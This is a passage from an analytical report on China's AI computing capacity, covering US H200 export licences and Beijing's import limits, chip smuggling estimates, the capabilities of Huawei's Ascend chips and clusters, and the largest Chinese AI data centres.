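In December 2025 the administration announced that it would allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington began reviewing export applications individually in January and later approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Deliveries were still negligible in mid-July, according to Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access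 in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026).

By then, Beijing was the main obstacle. In July, Chinese officials told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and should use domestic chips to serve users. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's US licence covered up to 100,000 chips, but that most of them had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* adds that these chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

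On 17 November Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China in the quarter to 25 October. It had since stopped shipping them and did not explain why. At an assumed price of $25,000 to $35,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy between 70,000 and 95,000 H200s.

Reports from the Chinese side suggest that fewer H200s reached the mainland. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each by early November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), and small quantities had arrived through intermediaries. The total is probably in the tens of thousands. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so even 60,000 would be less than a third of the number needed to finish a 10^27 FLOP training run in 100 days.

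The same article cites two people familiar with the matter as saying that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong. That is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales, because $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips would be $4,000 each, far below any plausible price. Nvidia may not have recorded most of them as sold, or the sources may have been counting licensed chips instead of delivered ones. The second explanation would fit the total of 579,868 US approvals given in *Trump administration cleared 580,000 Nvidia AI chips for China* (Mark, 2026), a post on a financial blog.

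If the chips are in Hong Kong, Beijing could add 600,000 H100e to the mainland's supply by approving their import. A single cluster of all these chips could complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in about a month, or a 10^28 FLOP run in about 11 months. A later US halt on exports would not remove the chips already there.

Chinese companies are ordering a weaker Nvidia chip, the RTX PRO 5500, which is made for workstations. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026), but one source said Nvidia might fill only 5 to 10% of the orders.

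### Smuggled chips

ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate combines figures for 2024 and 2025. For 2024, it uses the Center for a New American Security's median of 140,000 chips, with a 90% range of 17,500 to 780,000. For 2025, it assigns a range of plausible values to each uncertain input and draws from those ranges 200,000 times. The median result is 312,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 176,000 to 565,000.

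A single case can change these figures substantially. The 2025 median was 240,000 until news broke of an alleged $2.6 billion smuggling plot involving executives of the server maker Supermicro. Epoch AI's separate estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e is well above ChinaTalk's two-year total but within its range.

Grey-market prices suggest that smugglers are not meeting demand. By late October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne. Smuggled chips are also harder to keep running in a large cluster because Nvidia does not service them.

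Smuggled HBM is even harder to count. Epoch AI infers the quantity from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory and calls the result highly speculative. In 2025, Patel and colleagues had concluded from the distributors' return to normal revenue that this route was closed.

### A forecast for 2026

In early 2026, the researcher Erich Grunewald forecast that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents that year, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. The B300 is a recent Nvidia chip equivalent to roughly 2.5 H100e, so his median was about 800,000 H100e. He expected H200s to provide about 60% of the total and Huawei's domestically made Ascends about 25%, with smuggled chips and Ascends made illegally abroad supplying the rest.

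The total looks reasonable, but the mix of sources was very different from what he expected. Sixty per cent would have been about 480,000 H200s, roughly ten times as many as seem to have reached the mainland. Washington approved that many, so he mainly misjudged Beijing. Epoch AI estimates Ascend production at 880,000 H100e, more than four times the roughly 200,000 he expected. Much of the difference comes from the 950PR and 910Cs built with foreign memory.

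Huawei's output alone would equal about 350,000 B300-equivalents, slightly above his median. Adding smuggled chips at the 2025 rate would bring the total to nearly 500,000, still within his interval. If the H200s in Hong Kong also count as acquired, and the reported number is right, the total would exceed the top of that interval.

### Do export controls speed up Chinese production?

McGuire argues that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia and that export controls are the main reason. In his most generous scenario, Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, but its total computing output still falls from 5% of Nvidia's to 2%. His central scenario had 400,000 chips in 2025. Epoch AI's later production estimates are closer to the generous scenario, but they lead to the same conclusion. McGuire calculates that selling China 3 million H200s in 2026 would have given it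 more computing power that year than it could make for itself until at least 2028.

The opposing argument is that controls create a protected market for domestic chips. Developers who cannot buy Nvidia chips have to make Huawei's Ascend chips work, and the problems they find help Huawei improve its software and later designs. Epoch AI considers this plausible but says the process has barely begun, since Chinese labs still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them. Huawei's spending on chipmaking equipment also fits the argument, rising from almost nothing in 2022, the year the controls began, to $7.3 billion in 2024.

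Anthropic's *2028* (2026) rejects this view because China's large state chipmaking programmes began years before the controls. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and supports tighter controls, so it has an interest in the outcome. Its point about timing is sound, but the controls may still have made those programmes larger or more urgent.

Both sides could be partly right, because Huawei could grow faster under the controls and still fall further behind Nvidia. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to know what Huawei and CXMT would have built without the controls. Investment plans from before the US restricted HBM in December 2024 would help. If CXMT's current HBM programme is much larger or earlier than planned, the controls probably accelerated it. If CXMT has the money but cannot make enough working stacks with its equipment, that would support McGuire's argument.

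Large-scale H200 imports would also test whether the scarcity of Nvidia chips has been helping Huawei. Huawei's output in 2026 depends on its memory supply, so competition from Nvidia would probably not reduce it much at first. The evidence that scarcity had helped would be a drop in both orders for future Ascend chips and the effort developers put into Huawei's software.

Beijing's import limits complicate that test, because they protect Huawei even when Washington permits sales. McGuire thought China had refused the H20 mainly as a bargaining tactic to get better chips. Washington then offered the H200, but Beijing still blocked most imports. Beijing may be holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, but its actions also fit a policy of reserving the market for domestic chipmakers.

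## How Huawei's Ascend clusters work and what has been trained on them

Huawei compensates for slower chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system joins 384 Ascend 910Cs on a network fast enough for them to work like one very large server, whereas an Nvidia rack joins 72 chips in this way. Chinese developers have pretrained large language models on Ascend clusters, but the largest known training run on Chinese chips used about 10^25 FLOP, or 1% of the compute of a 10^27 FLOP run.

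### The 910C has no 8-bit floating-point mode

Each of the 910C's two dies has 64 GB of memory and can read it at 1.6 terabytes per second, according to *SMC-AI* (2026), a paper on simulating atoms. Engineers often count the dies as separate processors, so a cluster with 128 "NPUs" (neural processing units) may contain only 64 chips.

Huawei's technical paper *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) lists the number formats that the Ascend 910C chip supports: 16-bit floating point and 8-bit integers, but not 8-bit floating point. Floating-point numbers include an exponent, so even short ones can represent very large and very small values, whereas integers are evenly spaced over a much narrower range. 8-bit integers are precise enough for running a finished model, but the adjustments calculated during training vary too widely in size for them, so developers normally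 train on the 910C in 16-bit floating point.

Epoch AI's rating of 0.77 H100e does not reflect this limitation because it counts one 16-bit operation as two 8-bit ones. Throughput figures in Huawei's paper imply that the 910C performs about 1,500 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second, and its 16-bit speed is half that, about 750 trillion. An H100 performs 990 trillion in 16-bit and twice as many in 8-bit floating point. The rating is therefore fair if both chips train in 16-bit, but twice too high if the H100 trains in 8-bit. At 30% utilisation, a 100-day run of 10^27 FLOP in 16-bit would need about 510,000 910Cs, about twice the 250,000 implied by the rating.

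The Ascend 950 adds support for 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, which it performs at about 1,000 trillion operations per second. It is rated at only 0.5 H100e, but it can train a third faster than the 910C in 8-bit arithmetic, and about 390,000 of them could complete the same run. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the gain disappears in 16-bit arithmetic, where the 910C may be slightly faster. The 950PR version is a poor choice for training because it can read its memory at only 1.6 TB per second, compared with 4 TB per second for the 950DT.

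### From 384 chips to 8,192

A CloudMatrix 384 fills 16 racks. Twelve hold a total of 48 servers, each with eight 910Cs, and the other four hold network switches. Copper cables connect the chips within a rack, and optical links, which convert electrical signals to light and back, connect the racks. Huawei reports that bandwidth between servers is less than 3% lower than within a server, and latency is less than a microsecond higher. The network is also non-blocking, meaning all the chips can send data at full speed at once.

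The table compares one CloudMatrix system with one Nvidia GB300 rack. The totals are per-chip figures multiplied by the number of chips. A petaflop is 10^15 operations per second. The power figure for CloudMatrix is based on Tech Buzz China and Cunningham's estimate of 23 MW for 42 systems. The power figure for Nvidia is based on the earlier GB200, so a GB300 rack may need somewhat more.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB300 rack |
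|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| 16-bit speed | 290 petaflops | 180 petaflops |
| 8-bit floating-point speed | No such mode | 360 petaflops |
| Memory | 49 TB | 21 TB |
| Total memory bandwidth | 1,230 TB/s | 580 TB/s |
| Network speed per chip, each way | 0.4 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s |
| Power | 550 kW | about 150 kW |

Huawei's system is 60% faster than the Nvidia rack in 16-bit and has more than twice the memory, but it uses almost four times the power. If the Nvidia rack trains in 8-bit, it is faster than Huawei's system. The 510,000 910Cs needed for a 10^27 FLOP run would draw about 730 MW, compared with 160 MW for GB200s doing the same run in 8-bit.

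Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is due in the last quarter of 2026 and will connect up to 8,192 Ascend 950s. Each rack holds 64 chips, 16 racks form a group of 1,024, and another layer of switches joins eight groups. Epoch AI points out that Huawei cannot make a network of this size non-blocking, so data travelling between distant chips has to share links that may be congested. The advertised 1 TB per second is how fast a chip can send data into the network. The data may reach distant chips more slowly, and Huawei has not published the figures needed to calculate by how much.

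A SuperPoD is the largest group of chips that the 2026 design can put on its fastest network, but a cluster can contain many SuperPoDs. A second, slower network links CloudMatrix systems to one another and to older 910B servers, according to *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025). A full SuperPoD is rated at about the speed of 4,100 H100s, so a 10^27 FLOP training run in 100 days would need about 48 SuperPoDs connected over the slower network. No public record shows an Ascend cluster of that size in operation. The largest training run that Huawei has documented in detail used about 6,000 processors, and the largest cluster of Chinese chips that a developer has reported using for one model had just over 50,000.

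### Software and faults

Huawei's software for programming Ascend chips, CANN, is its equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA. It includes drivers, a library of ready-made operations and an adapter for PyTorch, the framework in which most researchers write their models. Moving a model from Nvidia chips can be fairly easy if the library has a fast version of every operation the model uses, but new model designs often need operations the library lacks.

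Developers write routines for Ascend chips in AscendC, a programming language that requires them to manage each movement of data between the chip's main memory and its small working memory. *Don't Regenerate, Debug* (2026) found that AI models almost never wrote a correct AscendC routine on the first attempt, partly because they had seen so few examples in training. Many of the failed routines ran but gave wrong answers.

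*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes in detail the work of porting models to Ascend. Yu set up two DeepSeek V4 models to answer requests on a server with 16 Ascend devices. He had to make twelve changes to the Ascend serving software's source code and turn off several features meant to speed it up. One bug corrupted the model's output without causing an error message. Under heavy load the devices crashed intermittently, with error codes that were little help in finding the cause, so he added a program that checked the server every 30 seconds and restarted it when it failed. Throughput peaked at about four simultaneous streams of requests and fell when he added more.

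Both models eventually worked correctly. Yu tested one server, chose models that use the least mature parts of the software, and did not run the same tests on Nvidia hardware, so his experience may be worse than average. But he was only serving models, and a crash during serving interrupts one server. A crash during training can stop thousands of chips and force the developer to restart from the last saved copy of the model.

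According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei engineers. It then went back to Nvidia.

### Measured utilisation

The best published utilisation figures for Ascend are about as high as those for Nvidia chips. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports that Huawei's Pangu team raised utilisation from 18.9% on about 4,000 processors to 30.0% on about 6,000. The team did this partly by simulating about 10,000 model designs on the Ascend 910B and picking one whose wide layers gave the chips more arithmetic to do for each piece of data they moved. The same group's *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) credits similar techniques with a 35% relative gain in utilisation on a smaller model.

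Utilisation was initially lower, at 11.67%, when the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, working with Huawei, further trained DeepSeek's V4-Pro on 910Cs with the standard open-source settings. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) traces the losses to two main causes. Communication between chips took up 52% of the measured time, and much of the rest went to DeepSeek's unusual attention mechanism, which relates each word to earlier ones. During this step, the chips' arithmetic units were mostly idle, waiting for data.

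The engineers changed how they divided the model among the chips, merged long chains of small operations, and had an AI agent rewrite the slowest routines, one of which then ran almost twelve times faster. Overall utilisation nearly tripled, to 34.22%. The 910C can evidently perform well on a very large model, but only after extensive tuning for that model, which in this case Huawei helped to do.

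For comparison, a pretraining run on Nvidia B300s reached 21% of rated speed, or 18% including the slow periods after restarts, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A slower chip can more easily reach a high percentage of its rated speed because it is easier to keep supplied with data. At 21%, a B300 does about 470 trillion useful operations per second, while a 910C at 34% does about 260 trillion. The models and training stages differ, so this is only a rough comparison.

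Utilisation figures also usually leave out time lost to crashes and restarts. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham assume that a large Ascend cluster makes progress only 40 to 75% of the time. At 30% utilisation while running, this lost time would raise the number of 910Cs needed for the 10^27 run from 510,000 to between 680,000 and 1.3 million.

### Huawei's and Z.ai's models

Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE is the best-documented case of pretraining on Ascend. The model has 718 billion parameters but uses only about 39 billion for each token, and Huawei reports performance comparable to that of DeepSeek R1. The training cluster processed 1.46 million tokens per second, which works out to about 3.4 × 10^17 useful operations per second. At that rate, it could do about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, or 0.3% of a 10^27 FLOP training run. Huawei designs the chips, writes their software and could shape the model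 to suit both, which are advantages other developers lack.

Z.ai said in January 2026 that it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator, entirely on Huawei hardware. This is evidence from outside Huawei that the company's software can support a complete training run, but it is weak evidence about frontier pretraining, because an image generator of this kind needs far less computing than a leading language model.

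### Meituan's LongCat-2.0

The largest reported run is by Meituan, a Chinese food delivery and local services company. It trained LongCat-2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips, according to The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia*. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which it uses about 48 billion per token, and Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens. The six-FLOP rule gives about 10^25 FLOP, which is 2% of Grok 4's training compute and 1% of a 10^27 FLOP run.

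The run is still important because it included pretraining and Meituan never had to return to an earlier saved version of the model. The resulting model is also competitive. Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* model card reports a score of 59.5% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of fixing problems in real software, compared with 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 69.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

Meituan has not named the chipmaker, but it disclosed that its accelerators had less memory than an Nvidia H800, which has 80 GB. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham infer that they were 910Bs or something similar, because a 910C has 128 GB. But a single 910C die has 64 GB, and Meituan's groups of up to 48 machines match the 48 servers in a CloudMatrix 384. The cluster could therefore have consisted of 910Cs with each die counted separately, in which case 50,000 accelerators would be 25,000 chips.

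Meituan reports that pretraining took "millions of accelerator-days", which allows a rough estimate of efficiency. If that means at least two million, each accelerator averaged no more than about 58 trillion useful operations per second, including any time lost to failures. For a 910C die, that would be 15% of the rated 16-bit speed, half the share Huawei reported for Pangu. At the same rate, a 10^27-operation run would need about two million dies, or one million 910Cs, for 100 days.

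### DeepSeek V4 and the leaked transcript

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026 in two versions, Pro and the smaller Flash. Hours later, Huawei said DeepSeek had used its chips for part of Flash's training, as Baptista reported for Reuters. Huawei did not specify which part, and the division of work between Huawei and Nvidia chips is unknown, according to Quartz (2026). According to the South China Morning Post, Huawei's engineers presented their work on V4 as preparation for serving the model to users, and the most advanced Chinese models still depended on American chips for training.

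The Shenzhen team, which included Huawei, further trained DeepSeek's finished V4 Pro model on at least 1,000 910Cs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. This showed that Ascend chips can update every parameter of a very large model. The project is not evidence about V4's original training, because DeepSeek had already done the far more expensive pretraining.

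A transcript that circulated online in July 2026 appears to record a private meeting at which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, answered investors' questions for about four hours. According to Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, Bloomberg then reported that DeepSeek had paused a funding round and that Liang was frustrated by the leak. His reaction suggests that the meeting was real, but it does not confirm every figure in the transcript. Liang was also trying to raise money, which gave him a reason to present the company's hardware as sufficient.

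In the transcript, Liang puts DeepSeek's allocation at about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considers equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham conclude that this many Huawei chips could serve DeepSeek's users and do much of its post-training. They do not take the allocation as evidence that DeepSeek pretrained V4 on Ascend.

The number of chips does not rule that out. If all 16,000 were 950s running without interruption at 30% utilisation, they could complete a run the size of LongCat-2.0's in about 24 days. The R2 failure suggests that reliability would have been the greater obstacle. A 10^27 FLOP run would take the same chips more than six years.

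### Can system design make up for weaker chips?

Huawei's case is strongest for serving models. Many large models consist of hundreds of "experts", or groups of parameters, and use only a few for each token. On a CloudMatrix, Huawei spreads DeepSeek-R1 over 320 dies with one expert on each, so each die holds less in memory and can process its share faster. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* reports more tokens per unit of rated speed than published results show for the H100 and H800. Like utilisation, this measure favours slower chips, but Tech Buzz China and Cunningham also find Huawei competitive in serving. They estimate that a GB300 delivers only about three times the output of a 950DT, with similar energy use per token.

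Their estimate for training is much less favourable, with one GB300 doing the work of eight to ten 910Cs or 950DTs. They put the training run for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, at about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. They estimate that a run of that size would take 50,000 950DTs about 49 days and 50,000 GB300s about five days. Their figures imply that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need about one million 950DTs for 100 days, close to the number of 910Cs implied by Meituan's results. One million is about two-thirds of all the Ascend chips Huawei expects to make in 2026.

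The measurements from Shenzhen help explain why a fast network helps less with training. Sending tokens to experts, which CloudMatrix handles especially well, took only 14.5% of the communication time. Most of the rest went to combining partial results and passing data from one group of chips to the next. Because each die has only 64 GB of memory, the engineers had to split the model into many pieces, which added to this traffic.

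Epoch AI accepts that better systems could narrow the gap but sees too little evidence from real workloads to conclude that they close it. Larger systems also have more optical parts that can fail and need more software for coordination. Those who expect Huawei to overcome these problems can cite the threefold gain in Shenzhen and Meituan's run without rollbacks. Meituan has already operated a cluster several times larger than a full SuperPoD, so it could resolve much of the remaining uncertainty by publishing how long its run took and how often the chips failed.

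## The largest AI sites inside China

China's three largest known AI data centres are VNET's campus at Ulanqab and Huawei's at Horinger, both in Inner Mongolia, and Huawei's at Wuhu in the east. Ulanqab has an estimated 123,000 H100e and Horinger 81,000. Neither could complete a 5 × 10^26 FLOP training run in 100 days at 30% utilisation on the Huawei chips they use. Chinese companies have also announced sites of a gigawatt or more and opened two of them. The gigawatt figures are the power the buildings could supply, and filling one of these sites with chips would take a large part of Huawei's annual output.

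### Huawei Horinger

Horinger is the best studied of the three. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to identify which buildings hold AI hardware. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings, but the buildings in the North zone have too few cooling towers for AI chips. Four finished buildings in the other zones have enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power.

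Three of the four buildings were running by August 2026. One image shows what looks like vapour above a cooling tower, and another shows coloured ghosting around the fans, a sign that they were turning. About 76% of racks in the area are reportedly occupied, so Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) scales down its power estimate and lists 170 MW for the three working buildings.

To identify the chips, the researchers compared each building's opening date with Huawei's sales, allowing four months between sale and installation. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e (90% range: 36,000 to 141,000). Huawei owns the chips and probably rents them to many customers. In its documents, it describes the servers as designed for both training and running large models.

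Cottier and Bye put Horinger at 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Tennessee, based on the 1,112,000 H100e given in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). Epoch AI has since raised that figure to 1,475,000, which lowers the percentage to 5.5%. Horinger's fourth building should open in late December and bring the site to 104,000 H100e, or 7% of the revised figure.

Another building was under construction at Horinger in August. Epoch AI expects it to open in early 2028 with Ascend 950s, bringing the site to 141,000 H100e on 351 MW. Colossus 2 should have more than 1.8 million H100e a year earlier. It also provides about 2.5 times as much computing capacity per megawatt as Horinger does today.

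### VNET's Ulanqab campus

VNET is a Chinese company that builds data centres and rents them out. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that four buildings on VNET's Ulanqab campus hold 123,000 H100e on 221 MW, all in 910Cs. That would be about 160,000 chips. VNET has said the campus is intended for large language models, including training them.

Epoch AI names ByteDance as the owner and user of the chips but marks both as speculative. The guess is reasonable. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that ByteDance occupies roughly a fifth of China's data centre capacity and rents nearly all of it. Blackridge Research's *Top 5 Data Center Projects in China 2026* also lists a ByteDance project under construction in Ulanqab. The campus could still have several tenants, in which case the largest single job would use only part of it.

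The capacity estimate rests on weaker evidence than Horinger's. Epoch AI assumed that each building opened three months after its exterior was completed, and cited no signs of activity such as moving fans. It also doesn't mention any reduction for empty racks. If Horinger's 76% applied here, the campus would have about 93,000 H100e.

Other figures also suggest that 123,000 may be too high. At that level, the campus would have held about a quarter of all the 910Cs that Huawei had supplied by the end of 2025. Local authorities put the city's computing capacity at 190,000 petaflops in October 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes, Ulanqab is emerging as a computing*). If that figure refers to 16-bit speed, VNET's campus would account for almost two-thirds of it. Yet Caixin Global reports that Alibaba operates nearly half of the city's data centres, so either Epoch AI's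 estimate is too high or the city's total is incomplete.

Epoch AI expects nine buildings to be running by late 2027, with 388,000 H100e using 700 MW of power. Construction is well advanced, but filling the buildings with 910Cs would take about 345,000 more of the chips, or 80% of Huawei's estimated 910C output in 2026. VNET may have to use Ascend 950s instead.

### Wuhu and the other contenders

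Cottier and Bye searched China's main data centre hubs and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger: VNET's campus and Huawei's site at Wuhu. In September 2026 Huawei presented a new building at Wuhu that stacks cooling, computing and power equipment on separate floors, with batteries on the roof. *2026，芯片之外的胜负，挪进了机房* (智能相对论, 2026) gives the building's design capacity as 100,000 chips and 168 MW. That would be 77,000 H100e if the chips were 910Cs, or 50,000 if they were 950DTs. Huawei is building the same design at Horinger and at Gui'an in the south-west, according to *华为发布全球首个3D数据中心，携手产业共建AIDC新范式* (方, 2026).

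Wuhu could grow well beyond Huawei's own buildings. TechRadar's *China's Project Stargate rival is pushing new data centers across the country* describes a $37 billion project on a 760-acre river island there, which Huawei will share with the three state telecom companies, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom. The island would hold a single cluster only if the four operators agreed to connect their machines and assign them to the same job.

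Everlyn and colleagues put China's total data centre capacity at more than 24 GW, and the state telecom companies own about a third of it. Most of the industry developed to serve many small customers, so these figures are a poor guide to AI clusters. The nearest rival on power is the second phase of China Telecom's Lin-gang centre in Shanghai, which Blackridge Research lists at 290 MW. It could hold about 160,000 H100e if China Telecom filled it with 910Cs as densely as VNET's campus, but its power capacity isn't evidence that China Telecom will do so.

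Alibaba's measured site at Zhangbei has only 32,000 H100e. Its joint site with China Telecom in southern China opened with 10,000 of Alibaba's Zhenwu chips, according to Joshi's *Alibaba and China Telecom Launch Data Center with 10,000 Zhenwu AI Chips* (2026). At the average speed of Alibaba's chips to date, that is about 1,500 H100e. China Daily's *Ulaanqab seen as hub for mega AI data centers* (2026) lists Tencent among companies with computing facilities in Inner Mongolia but gives no sizes, and Cottier and Bye found no Tencent site comparable to the leading three.

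A cluster of Nvidia chips in China's far west would be more powerful than Horinger if it existed. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* cites a Bloomberg report on projects that officials in Xinjiang and Qinghai had approved. About 80,500 H100s and H200s would make up 70% of the planned capacity. A single cluster of that size, using 8-bit arithmetic, could complete a 5 × 10^26-operation training run in about four months, half the time Horinger would need. But US rules restricted shipments of both chips to China, and the approvals do not show that the developers obtained them.

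### The gigawatt sites

Z.ai has started up a 1 GW data centre that uses only Chinese chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips*, which draws on a Bloomberg report from July 2026. Its location is undisclosed. Tom's Hardware notes that China can build a data centre this large much faster than it can make the chips to fill it. If the whole gigawatt went to computing hardware, it would support about 720,000 Huawei 910Cs at the power each uses on VNET's campus, compared with the roughly 812,000 AI chips of all kinds that Huawei shipped in 2025.

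A full site would have about 550,000 H100e, nearly seven times Horinger's capacity. Cottier and Bye's ranking, published four months after the Bloomberg report, lists no such site among its leading contenders. They could have missed it, but more probably Z.ai has filled only part of the building, or the gigawatt figure is the site's eventual power draw.

Envision Group, a green technology company, opened its Galaxy Campus in Ulanqab on 6 August 2026. It told China Daily that the building can run 1 million AI chips in parallel and deliver at least 1 million petaflops. The campus has a planned capacity of 2 GW, according to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek's Ulanqab pivot taps China's energy strengths, natl plan* (2026).

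One petaflop per chip is the 8-bit speed of an Ascend 950, so a full building would have about 500,000 H100e. It would also take nearly all of the 1.07 million Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Envision was far short of this in October. By the city's own total, all of Ulanqab then had less than two-fifths of the capacity that Envision advertises for one building, even if the authorities counted in 16-bit and Envision in 8-bit. Envision designed the campus as a "token factory", mainly to run finished models.

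DeepSeek's project is at an earlier stage. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* cites a Bloomberg report of a roughly 1 GW site in Ulanqab that could begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028. DeepSeek has not confirmed the report. In August, China Daily's sources said the company was in talks with the city but had made no commitment, and was renting a limited amount of equipment from local providers.

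DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs there, according to TechNode, which cites people familiar with the matter who spoke to Bloomberg. That is half of the 950DTs Huawei is likely to make in 2026. The installation schedule depends on Huawei's production. DeepSeek would use the chips to run models for users and currently has no plans to train on them.

DeepSeek could still change its plan, because the 950DT can train models. At 30% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, 160,000 of them could complete a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations in about four months if DeepSeek had connected them for training. But a cluster that only serves users can be a collection of separate groups, each running its own copy of a model, so DeepSeek might spend less on the network between groups. Upgrading that network later would be harder than rescheduling the chips' work.

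### Why the sites gather in Inner Mongolia

Since 2022, China's government has encouraged developers to build in the west through a programme called "East Data, West Computing". Most of the country's data and users are in the crowded east, where electricity is expensive. The programme designates eight national computing hubs, plans the network between them, and steers energy-intensive work towards regions with cheap power. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that the programme also set a target for national computing capacity in 2025.

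Ulanqab is about 350 km from Beijing, and data makes the trip in 4 milliseconds. Its average temperature is 4.3°C, so outside air does much of the cooling. According to Envision, wind and solar supply 67% of the area's electricity. Some operators also have their own supply. Centrin Data, for example, runs a 16 km line to its data centre from a 300 MW wind and solar project.

Electricity in Ulanqab costs about 0.32 yuan ($0.048) per kilowatt-hour. Caixin Global reports that this can save a 1 GW data centre 5 billion yuan (about $740 million) a year. Such a site uses 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so the comparison must be with somewhere that charges about 0.9 yuan per kilowatt-hour, close to three times as much. Global Times reports a similar ratio between prices in Beijing and Hohhot, so the saving is realistic for a company choosing between Ulanqab and Beijing. But the annual saving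 is only about 2% of the $38 billion that Epoch AI estimates it costs to build and equip a gigawatt of AI data centre.

Wang Chaoyang of Alibaba Cloud told Caixin Global that training is moving west for cheap energy, while the work of answering users is moving east to be near them. He said clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips have already moved inland. Envision's and DeepSeek's sites in Ulanqab don't fit this split neatly, since both are meant mainly for running models, and a 4-millisecond delay makes little difference to someone waiting for a chatbot.

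### Plentiful power, scarce chips

China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States (Yew and Wen, 2026, *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*). It plans to add 1,500 GW of generating capacity between 2026 and 2030, more than the European Union's entire installed capacity, and the state grid companies plan to invest over $746 billion in the same period. Everlyn and colleagues describe Chinese data centre builders as largely free of power constraints.

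Chip inefficiency makes little difference at this scale. A 10^27 FLOP run on 910Cs would draw about 730 MW for 100 days, or 1.75 billion kilowatt-hours before cooling. That is less than 0.02% of China's annual electricity generation, and the electricity would cost around $84 million at Ulanqab's prices.

Huawei has no comparable surplus of chips. Zhou Yuefeng, the head of its cloud business, said in September that supply was tight and the company could not meet all demand, according to 澎湃新闻's *华为发布全球首个3D数据中心* (2026). Ulanqab had 720,000 server racks in October, but only 460,000 were in operation, and some of the rest may be waiting for chips.

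Empty racks are not always usable for AI, though. 智能相对论 argues that data center buildings are holding back computing, because a rack of AI servers now draws around 100 kilowatts, where older racks drew little more than ten, and operators have to redesign the power and cooling before installing one. Although the article promotes Huawei's new design, the problem it describes is real and helps explain how China can have both high vacancy and a shortage of AI capacity. New buildings can solve this problem in a year or two, but they won't ease the shortage of high-bandwidth memory that limits Ascend production.

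### Which thresholds a single site meets

The table assumes that each site uses all its hardware for one training run at 30% utilisation, though utilisation can be higher for a model tuned closely to Ascend chips. It assumes 8-bit training on DeepSeek's 950DTs but 16-bit training at VNET's campus and Horinger, because the 910C has no 8-bit floating-point mode.

| Site | Chip owner and likely user | Chips | H100e | Days for 5 × 10^26 | Days for 10^27 |
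|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNET Ulanqab, now | Possibly ByteDance | 910C | 123,000 | 159 | 317 |
| Huawei Horinger, now | Huawei; various customers | 910C, some 910B | 81,000 | 241 | 481 |
| VNET Ulanqab, late 2027 | Possibly ByteDance | 910C or later | 388,000 | 50 | 101 |
| Huawei Horinger, early 2028 | Huawei; various customers | Mostly 910C, some 950DT | 141,000 | 138 | 277 |
| DeepSeek, late 2027 or later | DeepSeek | 950DT | 80,000 | 121 | 241 |

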